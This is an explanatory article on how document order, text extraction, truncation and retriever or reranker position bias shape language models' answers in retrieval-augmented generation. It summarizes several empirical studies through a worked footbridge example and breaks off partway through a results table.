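# How order, readability and familiarity bias language models' use of retrieved documents

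## From search results to an answer: where bias can enter

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents and places their text in a language model's input, and the model then uses that text to answer a question. Chatbots with web search work this way. Their answers can depend on features of a document that don't affect whether it is correct, such as its place in the list of results, how cleanly software can extract its text, or how closely its wording resembles the model's training text.

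The AI company Anthropic saw what looks like a case of this while building a research feature for its Claude models, in which several agents (models that call tools such as web search in a loop) look for information in parallel. According to Anthropic's post *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025), human testers noticed that early agents consistently chose content farms (sites that mass-produce pages to rank high in search engines) over more authoritative sources that ranked lower, such as academic PDFs and personal blogs.

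This evidence is thin. Anthropic does not report how many searches the testers looked at or how often the agents chose badly. Content farms also rank higher than academic PDFs, are usually plain web pages that convert easily to text, and use stock phrasing that was probably very common in the model's training data. Any of these differences could explain what the testers saw, and so could an agent never opening the PDF. Anthropic adds that instructions about source quality helped, but such instructions would counteract all of these causes, so the improvement does not show which of them was responsible.

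### The path of a document

An invented example makes the steps easier to follow. A user asks in which year the Tarn Hollow footbridge reopened after a flood. The right answer is 2021. The search returns four pages:

1. a travel site's list of charming footbridges, which gives 2019
2. the page of a café near the bridge, with no date at all
3. a local walker's blog, which gives 2021
4. the county engineer's inspection report, a long PDF, which also gives 2021

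The blog and the report are answer-bearing documents because they contain the fact the user wants. The café page is a distractor because it looks relevant but does not help. The travel site contradicts the blog and the report, which is called a knowledge conflict.

Before any of these pages appear, the model has to write a search query, and it rarely reuses the user's own words. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, traced runs of ChatGPT's web search under four model settings. In the two settings with the most data, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, no run with visible queries sent the user's question to the search engine unchanged, and about two thirds of the runs for Chinese questions searched in English only. The wording matters because a page that the query misses cannot affect the answer, however good it is. A query about "visiting" the Tarn Hollow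 bridge will favour the travel site, and one about its "inspection" will favour the engineer.

The search system then ranks what it found. This list is usually much longer than the set of sources a user sees. Across the four settings, Jiang and colleagues counted averages of 19 to 74 main candidate pages per run, and six to eight cited pages.

In the simplest kind of RAG, the system passes the model the passages most similar to the query. An agent may instead have to choose which pages to open from their titles and snippets, and it can also stop without opening any. OpenAI's documentation for its web search tool, for example, lists searching, opening a page and searching within a page as separate actions, the last two only for reasoning models. If the travel site's snippet includes the words "reopened in 2019", the agent may never open the engineer's report. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive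 Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built a test with this structure, in which agents searched small collections of fictional documents. The snippets were nine words long and often revealed a page's main claim.

A model that opens a page may not receive all of its content. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, a documentation page from mid-2026, describes software that extracts text from PDFs automatically, does not support pages that JavaScript assembles in the browser, and cuts off text beyond a limit the developer can set. If the engineer's date is in a table on page 30, it may be cut off.

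Whatever survives is then serialized, or converted from a page, table or file into the single sequence of text that the model receives. A table row with the columns "closed" and "reopened" might become "Tarn Hollow 2018 2021", with the headings some lines above. But the model often still receives the layout in some form. *CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) examined 1,750 result texts from an agent's web searches and found that 93.2% contained headings in markdown (a notation that marks layout with ordinary characters) and 21.3% contained rows resembling a table.

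Software then puts some of the documents, in some order, into the context, which is all the text the model reads when it produces an answer. Anthropic's *Web search tool* describes an option that lets Claude write and run code to filter the results before they enter the context. This saves space but adds another selection step. For example, code that searches for the word "reopened" would discard an engineer's report that uses the phrase "returned to service" instead.

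### Tokens, attention and perplexity

A model processes the context as tokens, pieces of text that are often a short word or part of a longer one. Anthropic estimates that an average web page has about 2,500 tokens and a research paper in PDF about 125,000. OpenAI limits the context for its web search to 128,000 tokens, so one long PDF could nearly fill it. Systems truncate and filter retrieved text to stay within such limits.

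The model produces each new token using attention, which assigns weights to the earlier tokens and combines information from them in proportion to those weights. The weights depend on both the tokens and their positions, so moving the engineer's report from fourth place to first can change the answer even if its wording stays the same.

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. The model assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it, and perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. If every token had a probability of one tenth, the perplexity would be 10. The travel site's stock phrases would probably score low, and a garbled table from the PDF would score high. A low score means that the wording is familiar, not that the claim is true. A model with no information about Tarn Hollow might assign about the same probability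 to "reopened in 2019" and "reopened in 2021".

The last step is citation. Some models add citation markers as they write the answer. Anthropic's research system instead passes the finished text to a separate citation agent, which looks for passages in the documents that support each claim. In a design like that, a preference at the citation step could lead the agent to cite only the walker's blog and omit the engineer's report, without changing the text of the answer.

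These steps can also repeat. Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 Thinking ran more than one round of searches in 71.3% of runs. Later rounds were narrower, with 54.7% of queries restricted to a particular site, up from 25.1% in the first round. An agent that reads the travel site first might next search for "footbridge reopened 2019", so a small initial bias could affect which evidence it sees later.

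### Bias as a difference between two runs

With so many places for a preference to enter, it helps to fix what would count as one. The usual definition is counterfactual. Change one feature of a document, keep the evidence the same, and see whether the expected outcome changes:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y(f=a;\,q,D)\,\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y(f=b;\,q,D)\,\big]$$

Here *q* is the question, *D* is the evidence in the documents, and *f* is the feature being tested. Two settings of *f* are called *a* and *b*, such as "travel site first" and "engineer's report first". *Y* is the outcome, such as 1 if the answer gives 2019 and 0 if it does not. 𝔼 is the average over many generated answers, and Δ is the effect of the feature. If Δ is zero, the feature made no difference on average.

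Suppose the model answers the bridge question 20 times with the travel site first and gives 2019 in nine of those answers. With the report first it gives 2019 in four out of 20. The estimate of Δ is then 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25, or 25 percentage points. Experimenters usually average such differences over many questions. Xiao and Yu use

$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,Y_i(a) - Y_i(b)\,\big]$$

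where *n* is the number of questions with their document collections, *i* picks out one of them, and the hat on Δ marks an estimate. Each question serves as its own comparison, so hard questions cannot pile up on one side.

The averaging matters because models usually pick tokens partly at random, so two answers to the same input can differ. Because of this decoding noise, comparing one answer before a change with one after it shows very little about the change's effect. When Selvam and Ghosh regenerated 120 answers from unchanged input, the decision whether to cite a particular document flipped in 15% of them.

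Keeping *D* fixed is harder than it looks from the formula. Unlike reordering documents, turning prose into a list usually changes the wording. The two versions that Selvam and Ghosh compared made the same claims in somewhat different words, so they measured the effect of the whole rewrite, not of the layout alone.

A nonzero Δ can also be appropriate. Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026), in *What Gets Cited*, found that a source's relevance to the question was, as it should be, among the strongest influences on which of two sources a model cited first. A recent date also helped, which is sensible for a product review that lists prices but much less so for the year a bridge reopened. The word "bias" fits when the feature carries no information about whether the document is right.

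### Rank as evidence and rank as slot

Rank is a difficult case because it often carries information. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) describes how search engines rank pages by combining quality criteria with link analysis, which scores a page by the links that point to it. An agent that can open only one page, and knows only how a good search engine ranked the results, does well to open the first.

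If an experimenter shuffles the four bridge pages, first place no longer carries any information about quality, and an answer that changes with the shuffle is responding to position alone. But the model has no information about the shuffle, so its preference for the first document may be a sensible habit applied where it no longer holds. A swap test, which repeats a question with only one feature changed, can show that order affected the answer, but whether that effect was unreasonable depends on what other information the model had. Rank is one of the few clues available in a list of nine-word snippets, but it should count for almost nothing when the context includes the full text of the engineer's report, and a large effect of order is then hard to justify.

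Xiao and Yu's results partly fit that reasoning. Putting the page with the wrong answer first shifted most models towards that answer when the agents chose which pages to open, but mostly had no detectable effect when the models received all the evidence in full. The two conditions also differed in other ways, and Xiao and Yu do not present them as a matched test. Some models also gave the wrong answer after opening the page that supported the right one, which is hard to justify as a sensible use of rank.

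Ordinary search logs can't be used to separate the effect of a document's rank from that of its quality, because better pages tend to rank higher. In Selvam and Ghosh's data, the agent cited 85.1% of the documents it first encountered at rank 1 and 42.8% of those it first encountered at rank 5. When the researchers swapped the positions of two documents that supported the same fact, the higher position added 7.9 percentage points in one test and made no difference in another. These tests covered different sets of documents, so subtracting the smaller figure from the larger does not give the effect of quality. Still, it would be badly misleading to treat the 42-point gap as the effect of rank alone.

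Eye-tracking and click-log studies have long shown that a search result's position also affects how people respond to it. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), when there was no social influence, position bias was low for most language models and higher for the human participants.

### Four outcomes

The *Y* in the formula can stand for different things, and studies that appear to disagree have sometimes measured different ones.

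| Outcome | What the experimenter records | In the bridge example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether the answer is right | The answer gives 2021 |
| Side taken in a knowledge conflict | Which of the competing claims the answer adopts | 2019, 2021 or neither |
| Citation incidence | Whether the answer cites a given document at least once | The engineer's report appears among the citations |
| Citation count | How many times the answer cites that document | The report appears three times |

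Accuracy and the side a model takes are different measures because a model can decline to choose. In Xiao and Yu's order experiment, the model GLM-5 declined in 89% of trials, and those answers neither adopted the wrong claim nor gave the correct one. A feature could therefore move a model from a wrong answer to indecision, which would improve the side-taken measure without changing accuracy.

A model's citations can change without affecting its accuracy. The blog and the report both support 2021, so an answer that cites one instead of the other is just as correct. The two citation measures can also give different results. In Selvam and Ghosh's experiment, presenting a document in structured form instead of prose added half a citation per answer, but the effect on whether the model cited it at all was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

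Other studies measure outcomes similar to these but not identical. Vishwakarma and colleagues recorded which of two sources the answer cited first, but about 86% of their answers contained exactly one distinct link, so the first source cited was usually the only one. Definitions of a citation also vary. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) reports that nearly 40% of citations in the answer engines it covers never entered the body of the answer, so counting listed sources would give a different result from counting markers in the text. Neither count measures what the model relied on, since it could take the year from the walker's blog and cite the engineer's report.

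## What is lost or favoured before the model reads

Any step between the search and the model's context can drop the right document or rank it lower for reasons unrelated to whether it is right. The model that writes the answer usually gets no record of which documents were dropped.

### Answers that come late in a passage

Search over a large collection usually takes two stages, because careful comparison is slow. A fast retriever selects some candidates, and a reranker then tries to put them in a better order. Four kinds of model do most of this work:

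- BM25 scores a passage by the words it shares with the query, gives rare words more weight, and ignores word order.
- A dense embedding model turns the query and each passage into one vector (a list of numbers) apiece, and scores a passage by how similar its vector is to the query's.
- A ColBERT-style model keeps a separate vector for every token and compares the query's tokens with the passage's.
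- A full-interaction reranker processes the query and one passage together and gives the pair a score.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval*, tested whether these scores depend on where the answer appears in a passage (an earlier version of the study called this problem the "Myopic Trap"). They built two test sets. One sorts 92,749 questions from SQuAD, a standard question-answering dataset, by where the answer begins in passages that average 117 words. For the other, GPT-4o mini wrote questions about particular parts of 13,902 web passages of 500 to 1,024 words. The 25,775 questions that passed the checks are each tied to the beginning, middle or end of a passage.

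For each question a model had to rank the right passage above the others. The score, nDCG@10, is 100 if the right passage always comes first, falls as it slips down the top ten, and counts anything lower as zero. To compare positions, Zeng and colleagues defined a Position Sensitivity Index:

$$\mathrm{PSI} = 1 - \frac{\min(s_1,\dots,s_k)}{\max(s_1,\dots,s_k)}$$

Here *s*₁ to *s*ₖ are a model's scores for the *k* answer positions. A PSI of 0 means that position made no difference, and 0.5 means that the worst position scored half as much as the best. These are some of the results on the longer passages:

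| Kind of model | Model | Beginning | Middle | End | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | BM25 | 89.4 | 90.8 | 88.4 | 0.027 |
| Dense embedding | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 90.8 | 83.4 | 73.7 | 0.189 |
| Dense embedding | NV-Embed-v2 | 77.2 | 85.1 | 86.0 | 0.102 |
| ColBERT-style | jina-colbert-v2 | 91.7 | 56.5 | 45.9 | 0.499 |
| Reranker | Qwen3-Reranker-8B | 95.6 | 97.0 | 96.7 | 0.015 |

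The performance of dense and ColBERT-style models fell by 15.6% on average when the relevant text came later in a document, while that of BM25 and the rerankers barely changed. NV-Embed-v2 was an exception, performing worst when the relevant text was at the beginning.

The longer test set may make rerankers look slightly better than they are. Zeng and colleagues kept a question only if three other rerankers agreed on which third of the passage answered it, which probably removed some questions that rerankers find hard. But the tested rerankers were about as steady on the SQuAD questions, which did not go through that filter.

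A plausible cause is that a dense model must compress a whole passage into one vector, and that vector reflects the opening most. When Zeng and colleagues compared the vector for a full SQuAD passage with vectors for its parts, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large gave a similarity of 0.87 for the beginning and 0.73 for the end. This can't be the whole explanation, because NV-Embed-v2's full-passage vectors also resembled the beginnings most, yet the model was worst at finding answers there.

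Late answers are also more common in long passages, which are harder to encode wherever the answer is. *PosIR* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, separated the effects of position and length by comparing positions only among documents of similar length. It covers ten languages and 31 subject areas. The average PSI of ten embedding models rose from 0.18 for documents of up to 512 tokens to 0.41 for those between about 1,500 and 2,000. In the longest group, PSI ranged from 0.18 to 0.81 across models, and neither model size nor architecture clearly predicted which would do badly.

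This bias won't show up on leaderboards built on short texts. KaLM-Embedding-12B had the best score of the ten models on a popular multilingual benchmark, 75.7, but scored 27.7 on the longest *PosIR* documents. Splitting a long report into short chunks before indexing it should help, since the bias is smaller in short texts. However, a chunk cut from the middle of a table may lose the table's headings.

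Irrelevant features other than position also affect retrieval. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) describes dense models that rank short documents, and documents that repeat the query's wording, above documents that contain the evidence. Some retrievers also favour text written by language models.

### Rerankers that read a whole list

The rerankers in that study score one passage at a time, so the order of the candidates can't affect the scores. A language model used as a listwise reranker receives many passages at once and returns them in a new order. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (2025) describes an early example, RankGPT, which prompted ChatGPT or GPT-4 to list the passages' labels from most to least relevant. The full list was too long for the model's input, so RankGPT used a sliding window to rerank one overlapping section at a time.

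This makes a second kind of position bias possible, based on where a passage sits in the list rather than where the answer sits in the passage. Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, took 20 candidates per query and moved the relevant passage through every slot from first to last. Existing rerankers did worse when it started lower in the list. *ResRank* (2026) reports that reversing BM25's order lowered its reranker's average score on BEIR, a collection of retrieval benchmarks, by more than six points. An earlier paper, *ListT5* (2024), found that shuffling the candidates lowered the score of RankGPT with GPT-3.5 by 8.8 points.

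Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain these effects. *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models* (2026) found that repeated runs with identical settings gave consistent scores, while changing the order of the candidates could change how well the reranker performed.

Qiao and colleagues drew a causal diagram that attributes the bias to two sources, the architecture of language models, which can give early tokens extra attention, and the data used for fine-tuning (further training on a specific task). Rerankers often learn from lists based on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries and passages. A retriever has already sorted these lists, so the relevant passages are mostly near the top, and a model can lower its training error by learning to leave early passages where they are. Software can add to the effect. When a model omits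 some labels from its output, the software often appends those passages in their original order.

The diagram is a hypothesis. The experiments don't test each arrow separately, but they do support the one from the training data. After fine-tuning on lists that had not been rearranged, the reranker averaged 50.2 on ten datasets when candidates arrived in the retriever's order and 40.3 when they were shuffled. When Qiao and colleagues rearranged the training lists so that each passage appeared in varied positions, the average was 51.9 in both conditions. Rearranging the lists added only 1.7 points when candidates were in the retriever's order, so its main effect was to remove the dependence on order rather than to improve the reranker overall.

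Evidence also supports the architectural explanation. The reranker in *Self-Calibrated Listwise Reranking with Large Language Models* (2024) encodes each candidate separately. Although its training lists kept the retriever's order, reversing or shuffling the candidates at test time did not significantly reduce performance. The two results are compatible because a model can learn that early slots usually contain the right passage only if its architecture gives it information about the slots. Changing either the data or the architecture can therefore be enough to prevent this bias.

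In ordinary use the bias is easy to miss, because the retriever has usually put good passages near the top. When the relevant passage was in the first three slots, Qiao and colleagues' corrected reranker did slightly worse than an older one, RankZephyr. The bias becomes a problem when passages aren't sorted by relevance, as when a news system sorts by date or a search merges results from several sources. The retriever's own bias can also add to the reranker's. If a dense retriever ranks the Tarn Hollow inspection report fifteenth because its date appears late in the text, a listwise reranker is less likely to move it up.

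The direction of position bias can differ too. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) had three small language models rerank films and books for users. They plotted results by position for one setting, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model ranking films. In that setting, items placed early in the input reached the top five less often than items placed late. The model had not been fine-tuned for ranking, so it had not learned from retriever-sorted lists. This fits Qiao and colleagues' account, but the comparison is only suggestive because recommending films is a different task.

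Bito and colleagues also found that removing the average advantage of a position does not make rankings stable. One correction method made an item's chance of ranking in the top five nearly equal across positions. But its rankings for different orders of the same items barely agreed, with a Kendall's τ below 0.13 (1 means identical rankings), compared with 0.58 to 0.70 without any correction. A study that reports only averages by position would not show this instability.

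### Text that extraction loses

All of this assumes the passage exists as text. For a scanned PDF, software has to recognise the characters in an image, work out the reading order of columns and paragraphs, and rebuild any tables.

In *OCR Hinders RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much errors in text extraction harm a system's answers. OCR stands for optical character recognition, but they use the term for the whole job of turning a page into structured text. Their benchmark, OHRBench, has 8,498 questions about 1,261 PDFs, which total 8,561 pages and come from seven areas such as law, finance and manuals. They ran the same question-answering system on a reference text corrected by experts and on the output of several extraction tools. The model received the best two chunks each time, so any difference in the answers comes from the extraction.

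The scores below are F1 scores, which measure how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. MinerU is a conventional tool that handles layout, text and tables in separate steps. Qwen2.5-VL-72B is a language model that also processes images.

| Where the answer was | Reference text | MinerU | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 45.0 | 41.4 | 40.6 |
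| Table | 34.6 | 28.5 | 31.1 |
| Chart | 32.9 | 9.3 | 19.0 |
| Paragraphs that had to be joined in order | 18.7 | 17.8 | 8.8 |
| All questions | 36.1 | 30.0 | 31.1 |

Even the best tool lost five points, or 14%. The tools lost different things: MinerU kept the reading order but could not parse charts, while the vision model was better at charts but often failed to join paragraphs correctly. The tools date from 2024 and early 2025 and were paired with small language models, so newer systems may lose less, though the differences between tools will probably last longer than the exact numbers.

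The usual measure of extraction quality, the number of character edits needed to correct the output, predicted retrieval quality poorly. MinerU's text needed fewer edits than Marker's, but retrieval worked better on Marker's, scoring 56.6 against 50.1. A hundred misplaced spaces may do no harm, but one wrong digit in a date, which counts as a single edit, can make the answer wrong.

Zhang and colleagues tested this difference by deliberately adding errors. Severe recognition errors that changed the content cut the performance of most retrievers and language models by nearly half. Changes to formatting alone, such as extra bold markers or a different notation for formulas, had little effect on performance on questions about plain text. They had more effect on questions about tables, formulas and charts, where the largest losses were 12.7% in retrieval and 9.1% in answering.

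Web pages can fail earlier, during download. If scripts assemble a page in the browser, a program that downloads only the source gets menus and code but no article. Some sites refuse automated requests, or return a login form or an error message instead of the page. A system that doesn't check for this may store the form or message as if it were the document. OHRBench can't show how often these failures happen, because it starts from PDFs that the researchers already had.

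### Cut-offs at a fixed length

Besides the context limit, a system can limit the length of text it indexes and reranks. ColBERTv2, for example, processes at most 512 tokens, roughly 400 English words, so any text after that doesn't affect the score.

Standard tests make such limits look harmless. In *Positional Bias in Long-Document Ranking*, Boytsov, Akinpelu and colleagues (2025) compared over 20 models for ranking long documents with simply cutting every document off after 512 tokens. On three widely used benchmarks, no long-document model was more than 5% better on average. They suggest this is because the relevant passages in these collections tend to come early, so cutting off the rest of the document did little harm.

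*Positional Bias in Long-Document Ranking* then tests models on a dataset in which the answer never comes early. Each document begins with more than 512 tokens of irrelevant passages, followed by the relevant passage mixed at random with more irrelevant ones. Many models did no better than chance on these documents, including versions of RankGPT running on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The test probably exaggerates the failure, because the documents are strings of unrelated passages, unlike any real report. It still undermines the benchmark results as evidence that truncation is safe, and those benchmarks rarely contain answers like a date on page 30 of an inspection report.

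### Keeping the structure of a web page

Converting a web page to plain text removes the marks that show which words are headings and which numbers share a table row. In *HtmlRAG*, Tan, Dou and colleagues (2024) proposed instead giving the model HTML, the code that defines a page's structure. The obstacle is size, because the pages they collected averaged over 80,000 tokens, more than 90% of them styling, scripts, comments and other material of no use to the model.

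Their method shortens the pages in three steps:

1. Fixed rules delete styles, scripts, comments and long tag attributes, then merge redundant nested tags and remove empty ones. This step does not depend on the question.
2. The software joins all the retrieved pages into one tree and groups it into blocks of up to 256 words. An embedding model scores each block against the question, and the software deletes the lowest-scoring blocks until the rest fits a set length.
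3. The software divides what is left into blocks of up to 128 words. A small language model, fine-tuned on 2,635 examples, scores these finer blocks, and the software deletes the weakest again.

In the third step, the language model has the whole remaining page and the question as input. A block's score is the log-probability that the model would write out the path of tags leading to that block:

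$$\mathrm{Score}(b) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(t_i)$$

Here *t*₁ to *t*ₙ (with *n* = *N*) are the tokens in the path to block *b*, and each probability compares a token only with the alternatives at the same branch of the tree. Where only one token is possible, its probability is 1 and the model does not need to run. For 20 retrieved pages, the three steps reduced the total from 1.6 million tokens to 135,000, then 8,000, then 4,000.

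Tan and colleagues tested 400 questions from each of six datasets. With Llama-3.1-70B and a 4,000-token limit, HtmlRAG beat the best alternative on all five short-answer datasets, by 0.5 to 1.25 percentage points on their main measures. They mark these gains as statistically significant, but the smallest is two questions out of 400. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the differences ranged from a gain of 3.25 points to a loss of 1.25.

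These comparisons also mix the effect of the HTML format with that of a trained system for choosing blocks. A more direct test gave the 70B model either cleaned HTML or plain text, with no pruning and a much higher length limit. HTML was ahead by 1.25 to 2 points on three datasets and behind by 1 to 1.75 on the other two. Omitting the third step made a larger difference, lowering the score by 6.5 points on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions. Most of HtmlRAG's advantage therefore seems to come from choosing the right blocks, and the case for HTML over plain text is weak on this evidence. Raw HTML did much worse than cleaned HTML or plain text, scoring 44% on ASQA against 59.75% for plain text.

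Pruning can also remove evidence. Tan and colleagues note that embeddings of very small blocks are often vague, so a short table row like "Tarn Hollow 2018 2021" could be among the first removed.

### Missing evidence and discounted evidence

Suppose the system answers that the Tarn Hollow footbridge reopened in 2019, although the engineer's report gives 2021. The report's date may have been missing from the context, or it may have been there but had too little influence. A record of what each step passed on can show which happened, which the answer alone doesn't.

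| What the record shows | Likely cause | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| The report is not among the candidates | The query or the retriever missed it | A new query, or BM25 alongside the dense retriever |
| The report is a candidate but was not passed on | A reranker or an agent placed it too low | Passing on more candidates, or reranking them in several orders |
| The report was passed on without the date | Extraction failed, or a length limit cut the date off | Another extraction tool, or fetching the missing pages |
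| The date is in the context and the answer is still 2019 | The model gave the date too little weight | Swap tests, followed by changes to the order, the prompt or the model |

OHRBench shows roughly how such losses add up. Using the reference text, the models scored 43.9 when Zhang and colleagues gave them the page containing the answer, and 36.1 when given only the two retrieved chunks. Imperfect retrieval therefore lowered the score by about eight points before any extraction error, and the best extraction tool lowered it by another five. The eight-point difference is approximate because a page and two chunks contain different amounts of text.

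Some cases don't fit a single row of the table. If extraction keeps the numbers "2018 2021" but drops the column headings, the context contains the right year but nothing that identifies it as the year of reopening. Searching the context for "2021" would then wrongly suggest that the model had discounted good evidence. A safer test is to replace the extracted text with a correct copy of the engineer's sentence, in the same place, and run the question several times. If the answers change to 2021, the fault was in the extracted text, and reordering the documents would have been the wrong fix.

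## How document order changes answers

Even when the right text reaches the model intact, its position among the other documents can affect the answer. The best-known evidence is *Lost in the Middle* (2023), by Nelson Liu and colleagues. They gave language models a question, one document that contained the answer and several distractors that did not, then varied the position of the document with the answer. Accuracy was highest when that document came first or last and lowest when it came in the middle.

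The models are long out of date, but researchers still use the design and the terms that developed around it. A primacy bias favors information at the beginning of the context, and a recency bias favors information at the end. A model with both biases shows the U-shaped curve. The Tarn Hollow engineer's report would influence such a model's answer most at either end of the list and least between the travel site and the café.

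### The curve depends on the model and the other documents

Later tests found other patterns. In *Lost but Not Only in the Middle*, Hutter, Rau and colleagues (2025) used shorter lists of five or ten 100-word passages and tried the answer-bearing passage in every position. They tested four small open models on Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real search queries, and HotpotQA, a set of questions that often need facts from two articles. In some lists the other passages were random, and in others they were distractors that BM25 had ranked highly for the question.

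The three larger models showed no significant position bias among unrelated passages, but they did among distractors, where the direction of the bias varied by model. With five passages from NQ, moving the answer from first to last among distractors lowered Llama 2's score by 12.45% and raised Mixtral's by 6.81%. Among unrelated passages, the corresponding changes were 1.16% and 1.95%. On HotpotQA, Llama 2's scores formed an upside-down U, higher in the three middle positions than at either end.

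Position may work like a tie-breaker. If only one passage mentions the footbridge, the model can find that passage wherever it appears, but if all five do, small advantages of position start to matter. A test with random filler text can therefore make a model look less sensitive to order than it would be on real search results, where most documents are at least on the right subject.

The best position for a relevant passage may also depend on the kind of question. *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) studied questions that require two to four linked facts and found that relevant passages helped most at the end of the context and least in the middle. No single position is best for every model and task, so always putting the top result first may help one model and hurt another.

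### The middle dip fades in very long inputs

Some tests found no dip in the middle at all. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, noticed that studies reporting the dip had used inputs of up to about 6,000 tokens, while one that failed to find it had used about 100,000. They suspected that the important quantity was the length of the input relative to the model's context window, the largest number of tokens it can process at once:

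$$L_{\mathrm{rel}} = \frac{L_{\mathrm{input}}}{L_{\mathrm{max}}}$$

To test this, they took six open models with windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Each question depended on a short passage, for example one that gives the relative ages of three people. They put the passage at the beginning, middle or end of irrelevant text that filled between 6% and 100% of the window. They measured the depth of the dip as

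$$\mathrm{LiMi} = (acc_F - acc_M) + (acc_L - acc_M)$$

where the three accuracies are for the first, middle and last positions. The formula applies only if both ends beat the middle, and otherwise LiMi is zero. A model that scores 90% at the beginning, 75% in the middle and 85% at the end has a LiMi of 15 + 10 = 25 points.

The dip in the middle was strongest when the input filled up to about half of the context window. With longer inputs, accuracy for passages at the beginning fell to or below the level for passages in the middle, while accuracy for passages at the end stayed fairly steady, so the U-shaped curve became an upward slope. With a full window, Llama 3 70B did best on reasoning questions when the passage was last and worst when it was first. Veseli and colleagues suggest that models may show the U-shaped bias mainly on shorter inputs because their training texts were mostly short.

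Anthropic estimates that an average web page is 2,500 tokens, so ten pages would fill about a fifth of a 128,000-token window. These results suggest that the middle pages would be at a disadvantage. If the system adds a research PDF that nearly fills the window, the pages at the beginning would be at a disadvantage instead. These predictions extrapolate from six models, and a newer model with a much larger window would need its own test.

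Veseli and colleagues also asked models two questions about each passage. One, from an existing dataset, required combining several statements, and the other, which the researchers added, was a more direct question whose answer appeared in the text. Qwen 2.5 32B answered 82% of the combining questions correctly when it also answered the direct question correctly, compared with 38% when it did not. When models answered the direct question correctly, position affected their accuracy on the combining question much less. This suggests that position mostly affects whether a model finds a fact, and has less effect on how the model then uses it.

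### Distractors also gain from good positions

These tests all use a single relevant passage in a known place, which real searches often lack. A real list of results can contain several documents with the answer or none, along with others that are very misleading. In *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) studied position bias in such lists.

The experiments used Qwen 2.5 7B and three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The questions came from three standard factual datasets, NQ, TriviaQA and PopQA, and the passages came from Wikipedia. PopQA includes many questions about obscure people and things. Another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged which passages contained the answer and which of the models' answers were correct.

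Cuconasu and colleagues needed a way to measure how misleading a passage is. They used the *distracting effect*, a measure that Cuconasu and Filice had helped to introduce in an earlier paper. A model receives a question *q* and one passage *p* that does not contain the answer, with an instruction to abstain if the passage doesn't answer the question. The distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

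$$DE_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{abstain} \mid q, p)$$

A passage that scores above 0.8 is a hard distractor, and one that scores below 0.2 is a weak distractor. In the bridge example, the café page would probably be a weak distractor because it contains no date. The travel site, which gives the wrong year, would be a hard distractor. Cuconasu and colleagues count every passage without the correct answer as irrelevant, even if it contains a wrong answer.

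In one of the paper's examples, the question is when the United States last hosted the Olympics. The reference answer is 2002, the year of the Salt Lake City winter games, and the second of five passages contains it. A hard distractor about the summer games mentions Atlanta in 1996. Qwen answered 1996 when that distractor was fifth and 2002 when it was third, though the relevant passage stayed second both times.

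The table below gives Qwen's accuracy, in percent, with the relevant passage at different positions in a list of five. The other four passages are all weak distractors in the first row and include one hard distractor in the other two rows.

| Other passages | Relevant passage 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak distractors only | 80.80 | 79.00 | 79.20 | 79.93 | 82.73 |
| Hard distractor in 3rd place | 75.13 | 73.80 | – | 72.40 | 76.73 |
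| Hard distractor in 5th place | 72.87 | 71.53 | 71.60 | 73.20 | – |

In the first row, accuracy follows a shallow U as the relevant passage changes position, with 3.7 points between the best and worst positions. Adding one hard distractor lowered accuracy by five to eight points, so for this model, whether a misleading passage was present mattered more than where the relevant one appeared. The distractor's own position had a less consistent effect. Moving it from third to fifth lowered accuracy by another 2.3 points when the relevant passage was first or second, but raised it by 0.8 points when the relevant passage was fourth.

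In a separate test, Cuconasu and colleagues moved a hard distractor through a list of weak ones. None of the passages contained the answer, so the model should always have abstained. Qwen answered anyway in 36–44% of cases when the hard distractor was at the beginning or end, and in 28–34% when it was in the middle. The beginning and end were also where the model made better use of a relevant passage.

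### Reordering real search results

Cuconasu and colleagues then gave the models the top five passages from actual searches, arranged in five ways:

- *Retrieved order* puts the highest-ranked passage first.
- *Reversed* puts it last, next to the question.
- *Shuffled* is a random order.
- *Maximum relevance* puts the highest-ranked passages where the model had been most accurate in the earlier tests. For Qwen, the top passage goes fifth, the next first, and the others fourth, third and second.
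- *Minimum distraction* puts the highest-ranked passages where hard distractors had done the least harm. For Qwen, the top passage goes third.

These are the accuracies, in percent, with a dense retriever followed by a reranker:

| Model | Retrieved order | Reversed | Shuffled | Maximum relevance | Minimum distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.53 | 71.33 | 71.00 | 71.73 | 70.80 |
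| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.80 | 68.00 | 66.73 | 67.33 | 66.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.13 | 69.60 | 69.87 | 69.60 | 69.27 |
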